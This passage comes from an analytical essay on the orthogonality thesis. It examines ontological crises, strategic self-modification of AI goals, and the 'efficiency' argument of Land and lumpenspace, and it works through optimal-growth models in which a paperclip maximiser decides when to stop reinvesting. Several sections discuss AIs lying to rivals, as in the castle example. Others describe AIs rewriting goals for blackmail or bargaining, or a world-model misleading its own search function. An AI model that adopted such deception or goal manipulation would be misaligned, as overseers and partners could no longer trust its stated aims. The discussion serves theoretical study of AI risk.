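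An agent that learns more about the world may be unable to translate its old goal into its new understanding. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. It might give up the goal.

Ontological crises therefore affect some goals more than others. A goal about souls may disappear, one about temperature may need reinterpreting, and one about a reward signal can continue unchanged. This is some evidence against the strong form, because Yudkowsky does not let its defenders excuse difficulties that are especially bad for particular goals. But an agent that made paperclips for money would also have to find out whether tiny paperclips counted, though it could ask its customer. This does not threaten the weak form, since an agent could have a goal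 stated from the start in terms of the best physics available.

### Goals about the agent's own mind

Armstrong's version of the thesis excludes goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The online post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that this exception covers far more goals than it appears to. An AI that wants to change the physical world is part of that world, and a powerful one is too important a part to ignore, so its model of the world must include itself.

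The post divides such an AI into much the same parts as the metalworks machine: a model of the world, a value function and a search function that chooses actions. The model constantly adjusts to match the world, while the search function chooses actions to make the world match the AI's values. The post argues that either could corrupt the other. A search function much more capable than the model might tamper with the model so that it shows success. A model much more capable than the search function might feed it misleading predictions so that it brings about the world the model predicted. To prevent the first problem, the designer has to add to the value function an instruction not to break the model. The post concludes that a powerful AI of this kind can't have just any values.

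Several commenters objected that an agent doesn't need this instruction as a separate goal. If it wants paperclips, it already has an instrumental reason to keep its model of whatever affects paperclips accurate. When it considers tampering with the model, it evaluates the idea with its current model, which correctly predicts that tampering won't produce any paperclips. Others objected to treating the parts of one agent as rivals with their own aims. One commenter imagined a search function that would turn left, where the paperclips are, and a model that invents a horde of zombies on the left to prevent this. The commenter argued that such a model would need an accurate picture of the world for its own use and a way to choose among possible deceptions, which would already make it a complete AI inside another one.

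These replies seem decisive against the general argument. Even if every powerful agent needed an extra instruction to protect its model, the instruction would be the same for an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants hospital beds, so it would give no reason to expect either goal to disappear.

Some goals concern the agent's own mind and can lead it to change what it wants. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to become motivated by compassion, which it pursues by acquiring a new goal. He suggests that something similar may happen when people decide to have a child. People who don't much like children now may still choose to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake, because they already want to become someone who loves a child or to have the experiences of a parent.

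An agent also has reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of memory and it will almost certainly never affect a decision. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. After proving the conjecture, the AI could delete the part that applies only if the conjecture is false. This hardly counts as changing its goal, because the deletion would never alter what it does.

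### Changing a goal to influence others

An agent has a better reason to change its goal if other agents can see what it wants. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows this to its enemies, who may then decide not to attack. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, he also suggests that criminal AI systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid being locked up.

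Miller and colleagues work out when such changes make sense. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it changes. This will usually happen only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. Changing its goal can achieve more than just acting differently because other agents may respond to the goal itself. In Häggström's example, a powerful AI threatens a paperclip maximiser unless it adopts a new goal. If the powerful AI can see what the maximiser really wants, pretending to have changed won't help.

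Promises are a less violent case. Suppose Alice can do an AI a favour worth 10 paperclips, and the AI offers her 3 paperclips' worth of resources in return. Once she has done the favour, keeping the promise would only leave the AI 3 paperclips worse off, so it would break it. Alice foresees this and doesn't do the favour, so the AI gains nothing. If the AI visibly rewrites itself to treat breaking a promise as being as bad as losing 5 paperclips, it will keep its promise. Alice can then trust it and do the favour, which leaves the AI 7 paperclips better off by its original goals.

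A good reputation could sometimes achieve the same thing. But Miller and colleagues point out that a reputation is less useful to an AI that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat one partner and then gain the next one's trust by making itself honest. Refusing to make itself honest would also look suspicious once everyone knew it could.

Complete honesty can be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but will only raid the fields if it can't tell whether the castle is strong. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker will know that silence means a weak castle, and the AI will lose 50 on average. If the attacker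 knows that the AI might lie, it can't rely on what the AI says, so it will only raid the fields and the AI will lose 20.

Miller and colleagues also expect AIs to adjust their goals for bargaining and blackmail. An agent that hates receiving less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get $80, unless it meets another agent like itself, in which case neither gets anything. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number of paperclips.

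Such changes can leave an agent with goals it would originally have rejected. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to care equally about both. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt the same values. By their new, mixed standard, the extra thumbtacks may make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, even though each change looked like an improvement when it was made. Miller and colleagues suggest that, during the first change, it should have added a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original standard. However, its allies may trust it less if it keeps such rules.

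How much an agent modifies its goals depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect a dominant AI to keep its goal, and one that faces a few strong rivals to modify it. The changes would be most extreme in a world crowded with AIs that all have the same technology and can't agree to limit competition, and where slightly weaker ones die. If an AI gets more resources by devoting a larger share of its utility function to influencing others, each will have to raise that share until it approaches 100%. They call convergence on a single utility function "merely a possibility".

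These examples count only against the reading of the thesis that covers every environment, because an AI without serious rivals has no reason to make such changes. The title of the paper's first draft, from January 2020, included "the Orthogonality Thesis". The published title changed this to "the Strong Orthogonality Thesis", with "strong" used in the paper's own sense.

Miller and colleagues argue that a more intelligent AI will understand game theory better, so its utility function will come to depend on its intelligence. Their own cases suggest a more complicated relationship. A very weak AI may be unable to rewrite itself, one about as strong as its rivals has good reason to do so, and one far stronger than its rivals can stop caring what they think. They also say their analysis gives no reason to think advanced AI is less risky.

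It is unclear how often an AI could prove its goals to others. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. This would be much harder for systems like today's, which have no separate utility function to show. Some deals also have a simpler solution that leaves the AI's original goal unchanged. In the promise example, the AI could deposit Alice's payment with a third party before she does the favour.

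### Successors that an agent cannot check

In the strategic cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one. An agent can also lose its goal by mistake. Bostrom warns that copying a human brain into a computer, or enhancing the copy later, could easily corrupt the copy's goals. An argument about what goals an agent wants its successor to have doesn't show that the agent can build such a successor.

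The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent, the Gödel machine, that avoids this danger. According to Wikipedia, it can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine that had to prove its successor's reasoning sound would therefore have trouble approving even a successor that reasoned exactly as it did. A practical agent would have to accept weaker evidence and some risk of error.

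An agent that maximises expected value may even accept a large risk of losing its goal. Suppose each upgrade doubles a paperclip maximiser's output but has a 2% chance of replacing its goal with one that leads to no paperclips. Each upgrade multiplies the expected output by 2 × 0.98, or 1.96, so by its own standard the agent should keep upgrading. After 50 upgrades, the chance that it still wants paperclips is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

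If the agent could cut the risk to its goal to 0.01% per upgrade by spending an extra year on checking each one, the goal would have a 99.5% chance of surviving all 50. An agent with no rivals could easily take that time, but one in a race might not be able to. The early upgrades are probably the most dangerous, because the agent is then at its least capable and may not understand its own design. A mature superintelligence might protect its goal almost perfectly, but that goal would be whichever one it had after the early upgrades.

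Random errors would make goals less stable without favouring any particular one. They would weaken the claim that arbitrary goals last through self-modification, but would not affect the weak form of the thesis. However, the errors may not be random. Christiano has suggested that agents can properly check their own parts only against goals tied to their sense data. If so, such goals would survive more upgrades, and repeated self-improvement would tend to favour them even if every agent tried to keep its original goals.

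## Is an agent more efficient if it wants intelligence or resources for their own sake?

A paperclip maximiser that spends an extra year checking each upgrade protects its goal but loses time. A rival that only wanted to become more intelligent might need less care, since almost any upgrade that worked would give it what it wanted. Some critics of orthogonality think this advantage is general. Their efficiency argument runs as follows:

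1. To achieve almost any goal, an agent needs resources and intelligence.
2. An agent that wants these only as means has extra work to do. It must check that its ways of getting them serve its further goal, and keep that goal clear as its picture of the world changes.
3. An agent that wants resources or intelligence for their own sake doesn't have this extra work.
4. So if the two agents start out equal, the one without a further goal gains resources and intelligence faster.
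5. Where agents compete, those that gain resources and intelligence fastest end up with nearly everything.
6. So the most powerful agents will be ones that want resources or intelligence for their own sake.

The argument's first premise is instrumental convergence, which both sides accept. Its distinctive claim is that having a goal beyond intelligence or resources slows an agent down. The premise about competition might fail if one agent defeated its rivals early. The argument doesn't need moral truths, and it gives no reason to expect the winners to be kind.

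The efficiency claim might be true without refuting Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, because someone who makes paperclips for money also has to keep track of paperclips. It counts more directly against the selection claim, that agents with arbitrary goals would arise and last.

### Land's version

Nick Land put forward the best-known version in a series of blog posts. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes one of them, *Against Orthogonality* (2013), at length. Land begins with what he calls Omohundro drives: self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and the acquisition of resources. He accepts that these are useful for almost any goal, but claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so there is nothing further for them to serve.

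Land draws his evidence from natural history. He writes that nature has never produced a terminal value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value" (hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ). Pollack finds this plausible, since loyalty and justice may have begun as habits that helped social mammals pass on their genes, and people now care about them for their own sake. But Pollack replies that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including the human ones that Land dismisses as "monkey business".

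Pollack's reply is fair, though Land could answer that people who choose such goals will lose. Evolutionary history is a bigger problem for Land's argument. Natural selection gave animals a direct desire for food because they couldn't work out why they needed it, and an animal that had to understand nutrition before eating would starve. The desire makes up for a lack of foresight, so an agent with plenty of foresight has less need of it. Such desires can also outlast their usefulness, as the human taste for sugar has. If means often become ends, some of those ends will do little to help the agents that hold them survive.

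Land's other argument, about what he calls the will-to-think, is that thinking happens only when something drives it, so a mind that didn't want to think would never become very intelligent, and a mind that wanted to think above all would improve fastest. To make the point, he adapts the story of Gandhi and the pill so that the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways nobody could foresee without taking it. Land asks whether there is anything we should trust above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks anyone who says yes undermines their own reasoning and will in practice lose to those who take the pill.

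One reader objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would involve. Both take time, which partly supports the efficiency argument. But an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake also has reason to hesitate, because a bad upgrade could damage its intelligence or its desire for more.

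In the online discussion of lumpenspace's essay, a critic accused Land of assuming that if intelligence must be a terminal goal, nothing else can be one. A defender answered that the will-to-think doesn't have to be terminal, only strong enough that no other drive overrides it. A paperclip maximiser could meet this condition for as long as thinking led to more paperclips. It would fail only when it had to choose between thinking and making paperclips, and the defender allowed that this might not happen until late in the history of the universe.

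### The computing cost of a narrow goal

Land's posts don't explain in any detail why a further goal would be a burden. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by lumpenspace, tries to explain this. It begins by conceding, among other things, that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. It also takes seriously the danger from crude but powerful systems that never reflect on their goals, but doubts that a more reflective mind would keep a simple goal it picked up in training.

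The essay lists five things a highly capable paperclip maximiser would have to do. The right-hand column of the table compares the maximiser's position with that of a rival that wants intelligence for its own sake.

| Task for the paperclip maximiser | Does the rival face it too? |
|---|---|
| Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win | Yes |
| Keep the concept of a paperclip clear through large changes in its ontology | It must keep the concept of intelligence clear instead |
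| Go on wanting paperclips after learning that this desire is an accident of its history | Yes, if its own desire has a similar history |
| Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive | Not if its motives are already the most adaptive ones |
| Defend its future territory against agents that pursue power directly | Yes |

The two agents share most of this work. Resisting more adaptive motives is a disadvantage only if wanting intelligence is more adaptive, which is what the argument is supposed to show. The remaining work is keeping the goal clear, which lumpenspace emphasizes most. People understand what paperclips are well enough for everyday use, but an agent in charge of whole regions of space would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and that rough human idea. lumpenspace accepts that it could do this, but expects it to lose a close competition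 against agents that have nothing to translate.

Every agent probably has something to translate. One commenter remarked that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless kinds of mathematics. An agent that wants intelligence must decide whether a billion quick minds are better than one deep one, and whether a huge table of stored answers counts as intelligence. "Intelligence" seems harder to define than "paperclip". Usable energy is easier to define than either, so the argument from translation favours an agent that hoards energy over the intelligence-seeking agent that Land and lumpenspace have in mind.

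The paperclip maximiser can also put off much of the work of deciding exactly what to make. It will need energy, factories and security under any definition of a paperclip, so it can spend a long time gathering these first.

In a stable environment, an agent with a narrow goal should need less computation than one that is curious about everything because, as *Orthogonality is expensive* notes, it can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward. lumpenspace's argument is stronger in a changing environment, where facts that the narrow agent ignored may start to matter.

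The essay also appeals to human history. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders descended from animals driven to seek food, mates and status. According to lumpenspace, intelligence broadened those drives, so that an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is reasonable evidence that goals can broaden as minds improve, but poor evidence that they converge on wanting intelligence, because the same process produced people who, in lumpenspace's own example, ruin their lives over chess.

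### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answers that all competent planning consists of pursuing one thing for the sake of another, so one more goal at the end of the chain adds very little work. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. It needs matter to make them and interstellar probes to find the matter. To build a probe, it must bring the parts together in one place, which means laying twenty more sets of rails for a cart full of titanium. At each stage it must avoid methods that would spoil later stages, such as melting down its only launch tower to make the rails.

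An agent that wants to hoard matter as an end in itself has to go through the same stages as one that wants matter for some other goal, and must take the same care not to spoil its later plans. Only their final goals differ, and nearly all of their thinking goes into intermediate questions, such as how to build a probe. An agent that couldn't fit small plans into larger ones couldn't build a factory or even walk across a room.

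An efficient planner can decide where the rails should go without thinking about what the titanium is for. It needs to consider its ultimate goal only when an option might have large and distant effects. Yudkowsky's example is a plan to get the rails laid by building an independent superintelligence that wants nothing except to lay rails. The hoarder would also have to rule out that plan.

He compares this with chess. The best chess engines evaluate every move by how it affects the chance of winning, rather than having competing parts, such as one that always protects the queen and another that always controls the centre, bid for the right to move. Chess has fixed rules and a clear end, so it can't show how a goal would hold up through a scientific revolution. But it is good evidence that wanting the means directly is not generally the best way to get them.

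Yudkowsky also considers a case where a further goal does make an agent noticeably less efficient. He imagines an agent that wants sentient beings to flourish, so it has to make sure that none of its own computations are suffering minds, which perhaps makes its planning 5% less efficient. He argues that the agent should still accept this loss, because the alternative is to build more efficient helpers that would hoard resources and never give them back, and the agent would consider such helpers worse than useless.

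This shows that the agent would be right to give up the 5%, but not that it could do so and still compete. A rival without such scruples would keep the 5%, however sensible the agent's choice was. The example also suggests that some goals would put an agent at a greater disadvantage than others. A paperclip maximiser can use any method that increases the final number of paperclips, whereas an agent with humane goals has to care about its methods at every stage. If the efficiency argument works at all, it may well work better against the goals that people would want to give an AI than against maximising paperclips.

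lumpenspace had anticipated the main reply, and grants that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computing power "for now" without valuing either terminally. The essay answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects on itself, revises its ontology and meets dangers that nobody could have predicted. This changes the subject somewhat. The original complaint was that a narrow goal uses up computation, whereas the new one is that a narrow goal is fragile. The second complaint may be right even if Yudkowsky has disposed of the first.

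A direct desire for knowledge probably helps most with dangers and discoveries that can't be predicted. But a paperclip maximiser could learn from experience that curiosity-driven research is worth funding. Suppose that one such project in 50 has returned 100 times its cost, and the others nothing. The projects return twice their cost on average, so a paperclip maximiser should fund them even if it can't tell which will succeed. If only one in 500 did so well, they would return a fifth of their cost. The paperclip maximiser would stop funding them, while an agent that loved knowledge for its own sake might carry on at a loss. Curiosity is therefore an advantage mainly when an agent doesn't yet have enough experience to judge whether the research is worthwhile.

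### Thinking out of habit and thinking when it pays

The liveliest exchange in the comments began with an objection from bounded rationality. A commenter argued that Land's followers forget that every computation uses energy, so selection works against detailed models, long deliberation and any intelligence beyond what a creature needs. This could help explain why evolution took so long to produce humans. Greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, but there may not always be new ones to find. Once there are none, the most competitive thing in the universe might be a swarm of self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume.

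Another reader made a similar point about ants, which thrive because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Small programs that could replicate using almost no resources, and copy useful tricks from each other, might overwhelm much cleverer ones. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. Others added that intelligence recovers the energy it uses, since the species that thinks most has taken most of the energy on Earth, and that the winners of a war between civilisations would probably combine many kinds of mind.

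In response to the objection about energy, lumpenspace said that more thinking is a sign of intelligence only if it gets the thinker closer to a goal. On this view, intelligence depends on being able to think hard when necessary, not on doing so all the time.

The answer is sensible, but it concedes much of the efficiency argument. An agent that thinks only when thinking gets it closer to a goal treats thought as a means. If that is the best way to think, then a paperclip maximiser already does it, and an agent that values thinking for its own sake has a reason to think more than is useful.

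Suppose an agent has 100 tonnes of material and can build either 50 simple probes or 10 clever ones. A clever probe brings back 15 tonnes of the surrounding matter whether or not rivals are guarding it. A simple probe brings back 5 tonnes if the matter is unguarded, but only 1 tonne if rivals are guarding it.

| Choice | Matter gained if nobody guards it | Matter gained if rivals guard it |
|---|---|---|
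| 50 simple probes | 250 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 10 clever probes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |

An agent that wants matter for its own sake builds simple probes in the first situation, where nobody is guarding anything, and clever probes in the second. A paperclip maximiser does the same, because it needs matter to make paperclips. An agent that valued clever minds for their own sake and didn't look ahead would build clever probes in both situations, and would end up with 100 tonnes less matter in the first. It could avoid this loss by building simple probes first and later turning the extra matter into clever minds, but it would then be pursuing matter for the sake of something else, as the paperclip maximiser does.

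Land's phrase "Omohundro drives" covers several different things, and an agent that wanted any one of them too much would neglect the others. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake therefore still has instrumental goals to manage. Only the goal of growth itself, in whatever form works best, would never lead an agent away from growth.

### What kind of cost would it have to be?

The dispute is about how much efficiency an agent loses by keeping track of a further goal, and when it loses it. lumpenspace doesn't estimate the loss, and Yudkowsky's 5% is a supposition.

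Some of a paperclip maximiser's disadvantage might be a one-time delay. After a revolution in physics, it may need to work out again what counts as a paperclip, but it could then grow as fast as a rival that wants intelligence or resources for their own sake.

The agent would also use resources to check particular decisions against its ultimate goal. Suppose one decision in a thousand has consequences distant enough to need this check, and that checking doubles the resources used to make the decision. The agent's thinking then takes 0.1% more resources. If thinking uses a tenth of all its resources, the check takes 0.01% of the total, and Yudkowsky's 5% would come to 0.5%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why checking plans could take very few resources even for an agent that takes its goal seriously.

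The efficiency argument needs a burden that keeps taking a share of the agent's growth, because otherwise the gap would stop widening. The best candidate is probably the work of keeping a growing number of helpers loyal. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay from the newsletter Structure and Guarantees, explains why a paperclip maximiser would need so many helpers. Threats could appear anywhere in its expanding territory, and signals can't travel faster than light, so a single central mind would often respond too late. A competent maximiser would have to place intelligent minds throughout the territory and let them act on their own, and those that specialised in local conditions would tend to do better. A commenter pointed out that the original machine would then have to make all of these minds share its goal, and keep sharing it in circumstances it hadn't foreseen.

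This burden would grow with the territory. But an agent that wanted to own all the matter itself would have the same problem, since its helpers might keep what they gathered. An agent would avoid this problem only if it didn't care who had the resources or intelligence, as long as someone did. It could let its descendants act independently, although they might then fight each other.

lumpenspace does name five observations that would count against the essay's view:

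- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in ontology;
- self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options;
- agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals, in humans or in AI;
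- a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

The list is useful, but most of it concerns whether goals last. Only the comparison between intelligence-seekers and agents with narrow targets tests efficiency, and it is not quite the right one, because a paperclip maximiser can have a narrow target and very flexible methods. A better test would take two agents with the same design and computing power, score one by the energy it holds and the other by something it can eventually use energy to obtain, and compare how fast they gather energy before either uses any.

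Yudkowsky's reply makes it likely that an agent that wants energy for its own sake and one that wants it for a further goal would gather it at nearly the same rate, at least when the further goal doesn't limit the agent's methods. Taylor, who has written sympathetically about Land, isn't convinced that Land has refuted Yudkowsky either. She expects a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI to agree on most practical questions for perhaps millions of years, since both would want energy, computers and probes. She expects them to disagree mainly about what to do with these resources in the end.

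Eventually, though, a paperclip maximiser has to make paperclips. As the title of *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* suggests, a tonne of steel can't be used for thinking, defence or gathering more steel once it has been made into paperclips. This is a much more obvious disadvantage than the effort of remembering what the steel is for, and its size depends on how early the agent starts making paperclips and how much steel it keeps in reserve.

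## Would an agent with another goal invest less in growth and research?

An agent deciding when to start making paperclips faces much the same choice as a nation or family deciding whether to spend its income now or invest it so it can spend more later. Economists have long studied that choice.

### Ramsey's problem

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, traces the modern theory of optimal growth to this article.

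Ramsey's nation lasts forever and wants only enjoyment, which depends on how much it consumes and how hard it works. He assumed that enjoyment has a maximum rate, which he called Bliss. Each year, the nation should save an amount that, multiplied by the extra enjoyment it would get from spending one more pound, equals the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has an income of £500 and would reach Bliss at 8 units of enjoyment a year. The family should save about £300. Spending the other £200 brings 3 units of enjoyment, and one more pound of spending would add about 1/60 of a unit. These figures satisfy the rule because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 8 and 3. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple explanation. If the family spends an extra pound, it will reach every later stage on its way to Bliss 1/300 of a year later.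 It is 5 units a year short of Bliss, so it loses 5/300 of a unit, or 1/60, through the delay, which is the same amount the extra pound brings.

The family doesn't value savings for their own sake, yet it saves 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. An agent can therefore want capital only as a means and still invest heavily. The family saves this much partly because it values later enjoyment as much as earlier enjoyment. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

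### Reinvest first, make paperclips later

The AK model is the simplest model of growth through investment. An economy with capital K, such as machines, produces A × K of output a year. The model assumes no diminishing returns, so the millionth machine is as productive as the first. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use a similar model for an economy in which machines can do all the work. They interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

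The paperclip calculations below are illustrations worked out here with invented numbers. They are not published findings or forecasts about real AI systems.

Suppose an agent can turn each unit of output into either one new machine or one batch of a million paperclips. If it reinvests a share s of its output AK, then each year its capital K grows by sAK and it makes (1 − s)AK batches. It wants as many paperclips as possible by year T and doesn't mind when it makes them.

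At time t, the agent can use a unit of output to make one batch immediately or to build a machine. The machine will make A batches a year for the remaining T − t years, for a total of A(T − t). Building it is better if A(T − t) is more than 1, that is, if t is earlier than T − 1/A. (The case for investing early is even stronger because the machine could add even more by building other machines.) After that time, a new machine can't make even one batch before the deadline. The same comparison applies to every unit of output, so the agent has no reason to divide its output. The best plan is to reinvest everything until T − 1/A and then make only paperclips.

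Let A be 0.1, so that a machine takes ten years to build a copy of itself, and let T be 100 years. An agent that starts with one machine and reinvests everything will have e^(0.1t) machines after t years. The table compares different times for switching from building machines to making paperclips.

| Year of switch | Machines at the switch | Batches made by year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
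| 50 | 148 | 742 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 5,962 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 6,680 |
| 99 | 19,930 | 1,993 |

The best time is year 90, which matches the formula. Until then, the paperclip maximiser does exactly what an agent that wanted only growth would do, and by then each has about 8,100 times its starting capital. The growth-seeker's capital then grows by another factor of e (about 2.7) while the paperclip maximiser makes paperclips. That factor would be the same for any value of A, because a higher growth rate shortens the final stretch proportionally.

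An agent that always spent 20% of its output on paperclips would grow by 8% a year instead of 10%. After 90 years it would have only about 1,340 machines, a sixth as many as with 10% growth. The efficiency argument depends on this kind of lasting disadvantage. But the agent would make only about 745 batches of paperclips in the whole century, less than a tenth as many as under the best plan. A capable paperclip maximiser would avoid this plan because it leads to so few paperclips.

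Huong (2020), in *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, proves a more general result for a planner that wants as much consumption as possible. The planner may care less about later consumption, and a growing workforce may leave less capital for each worker. If d is the sum of the discount rate and the rate of workforce growth, and is less than A, the planner should invest everything until the last

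(1/d) × ln(A / (A − d))

years and nothing after that. As d approaches zero, this final stretch approaches 1/A, the result above. If the whole planning period is no longer than the final stretch, the planner should never invest at all.

A perfectly patient agent that has no deadline and counts every paperclip equally would never make any, because it could always make more by waiting another year. The same problem arises in Wyeth and Hutter's example of an agent that keeps delaying an action for a slightly larger reward. In practice, an agent can probably reach only a limited amount of matter, so its growth would eventually slow down and give it a reason to start making paperclips.

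Diminishing returns would also make the agent switch earlier. If an extra machine added only 0.02 units of output a year by the time of the switch, it would take 50 years to produce as much as was used to build it, so the agent would make paperclips for the last 50 years instead of the last ten. Trammell and Korinek note that scarce natural resources could slow growth in this way even if machines did all the work, although they estimate that less than 5% of income now goes to natural resources.

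A paperclip maximiser should invest in research under the same conditions as a growth-seeker. Suppose a research project uses all of an agent's output for five years and then raises A from 0.10 to 0.12. A growth-seeker that starts the project immediately will have about 26,900 machines after 90 years, compared with 8,100 without the project. A paperclip maximiser that does the same will make about 32,900 batches by year 100, compared with 8,100. Either agent ends up with more of what it wants if more than 30 years remain when it starts the project. The example treats the result of the research as certain, but real discoveries may become harder to make.

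### Impatience and diminishing value

Some agents with goals other than growth would invest less. One reason is time preference, the tendency to value a result less because it comes later. In Huong's formula, an agent with A = 0.1 and a time preference of 5% a year reinvests everything until 14 years before the deadline. At 9% it stops 26 years before the deadline, and above 10% it never invests. Over a century, impatience therefore has a fairly small effect on this kind of agent until it gets close to the return on investment, here 10%. Ramsey thought that a nation whose time preference exceeded its return on investment, and which could also borrow, would use up its capital and go into debt until it could barely survive.

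An agent may also care less about each extra paperclip in years when it already makes many. Economists measure this with a number θ. If production in a year rises by 1%, the value of an extra paperclip that year falls by about θ%. With θ = 0, every paperclip counts equally.

For an agent with no deadline, the best plan follows from a balance. Waiting a year earns a return r but costs the agent ρ, its time preference. As production grows at rate g, the value of an extra paperclip also falls by θ × g a year. The agent is indifferent between making one more paperclip now and waiting when

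r − ρ = θ × g.

If it reinvests a constant share s of its output, its growth rate g is s × r. It follows that

s = (r − ρ) / (θ × r).

*Economic Growth Lecture 8* (Acemoglu, 2022) gives a version of this formula that also accounts for population growth and machines wearing out. In the AK model, r equals A if machines don't wear out. Ramsey had already found that the share is constant in a case like this, and that it doesn't depend on the interest rate if the agent has no time preference.

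| Time preference ρ | θ | Share reinvested when r = 10% | Growth a year | Capital after 90 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 80% | 8% | 1,340 |
| 5% | 1 | 50% | 5% | 90 |
| 2% | 2 | 40% | 4% | 37 |

The agent in the first row does best by spending 20% of its output on paperclips every year, although the same plan was a poor one for an agent that wanted the largest total. The agent in the last row is only slightly impatient, but after 90 years it has less than half a percent of a growth-seeker's capital.

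Diminishing value has this effect only if the agent judges each year's production separately, as people do with meals. Suppose the agent instead cares about the square root of the total number of paperclips it ever makes. A larger total still has a larger square root, so the agent should reinvest everything for 90 years, as it would if every paperclip counted equally. The square root would matter if the agent had to choose between gambles, because it would prefer a safe moderate total to a small chance of a huge one.

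Nothing in these formulas refers to paperclips, so an agent that wants staples will invest just as much if it has the same time preference and the same θ. Humane goals are likely to involve more spending along the way, because an agent that cares about people can't leave them hungry for 90 years while it builds machines. This puts humane goals at a greater disadvantage than a goal of maximising paperclips. Yudkowsky's example of an agent that must avoid creating suffering minds also suggested this.

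An agent that wants machines for their own sake has an advantage. It gets what it wants by building them, so even if it is extremely impatient, it has no reason to spend its output on anything else. But impatience could still lead it to invest in the wrong things. Suppose it wants to own as many machines as possible each year and discounts later years by 20% a year. It would reject the research project, because five years without growth would matter more to it than all the extra machines it would own afterwards. A patient paperclip maximiser would accept the project and eventually overtake the impatient agent.

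In the model, patience has a large effect on growth, but the model gives little reason to think that wanting something other than growth makes an agent impatient. Differences in patience would matter a great deal when agents compete, because the most patient agent might end up owning nearly everything.

### When the agent can't see far ahead

All these agents can work out the consequences of their plans over any period. A bounded agent may look only H years ahead. Suppose it still wants as many paperclips as possible but ignores everything after those H years, including anything it could do with its remaining machines.

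A new machine then seems to be worth A × H batches, the number it could make within the period the agent considers. The agent therefore invests in a machine instead of making paperclips immediately only if A × H is more than 1. This requires H to be more than 1/A, which is ten years in this example. An agent that wants machines for their own sake will build them even if it looks only a year ahead.

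Looking slightly further ahead can make an enormous difference. A paperclip maximiser that always looks nine years ahead never builds a machine, and makes ten batches in a century. One that looks 11 years ahead keeps reinvesting until it sees the deadline approaching, then switches to paperclips in year 90 and makes 8,103 batches. With no deadline, it would never make any paperclips, because each year it would plan to invest for one more year and then start. Ramsey saw a related problem with discount rates that vary over time, which can make a nation's preferences in one year conflict with its preferences in another, so he allowed only a constant rate.

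This is the best case for the efficiency argument. Agents with poor foresight do better if they directly want the things that help them grow, just as animals do better if they directly want food. But agents need much less foresight when growth is fast. If a machine could build a copy of itself in a year, A would be 1, and a paperclip maximiser would invest if it looked just over a year ahead.

Wanting machines for their own sake makes up for poor foresight only when the benefit comes soon. Suppose a growth-seeker judges each plan by how many machines it will own at the end of its planning period. It will reject the research project unless that period is longer than 30 years, because the project leaves it with fewer machines until then. An agent that valued research for its own sake would accept the project, but it would also fund research that never paid off.

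### A learned value for capital

Chess programs such as Stockfish can search only a limited number of moves ahead, so they estimate how good a position is. A simple program might count a queen as worth nine pawns, and will then protect its queen even when its search hasn't yet found a way for the queen to help it win.

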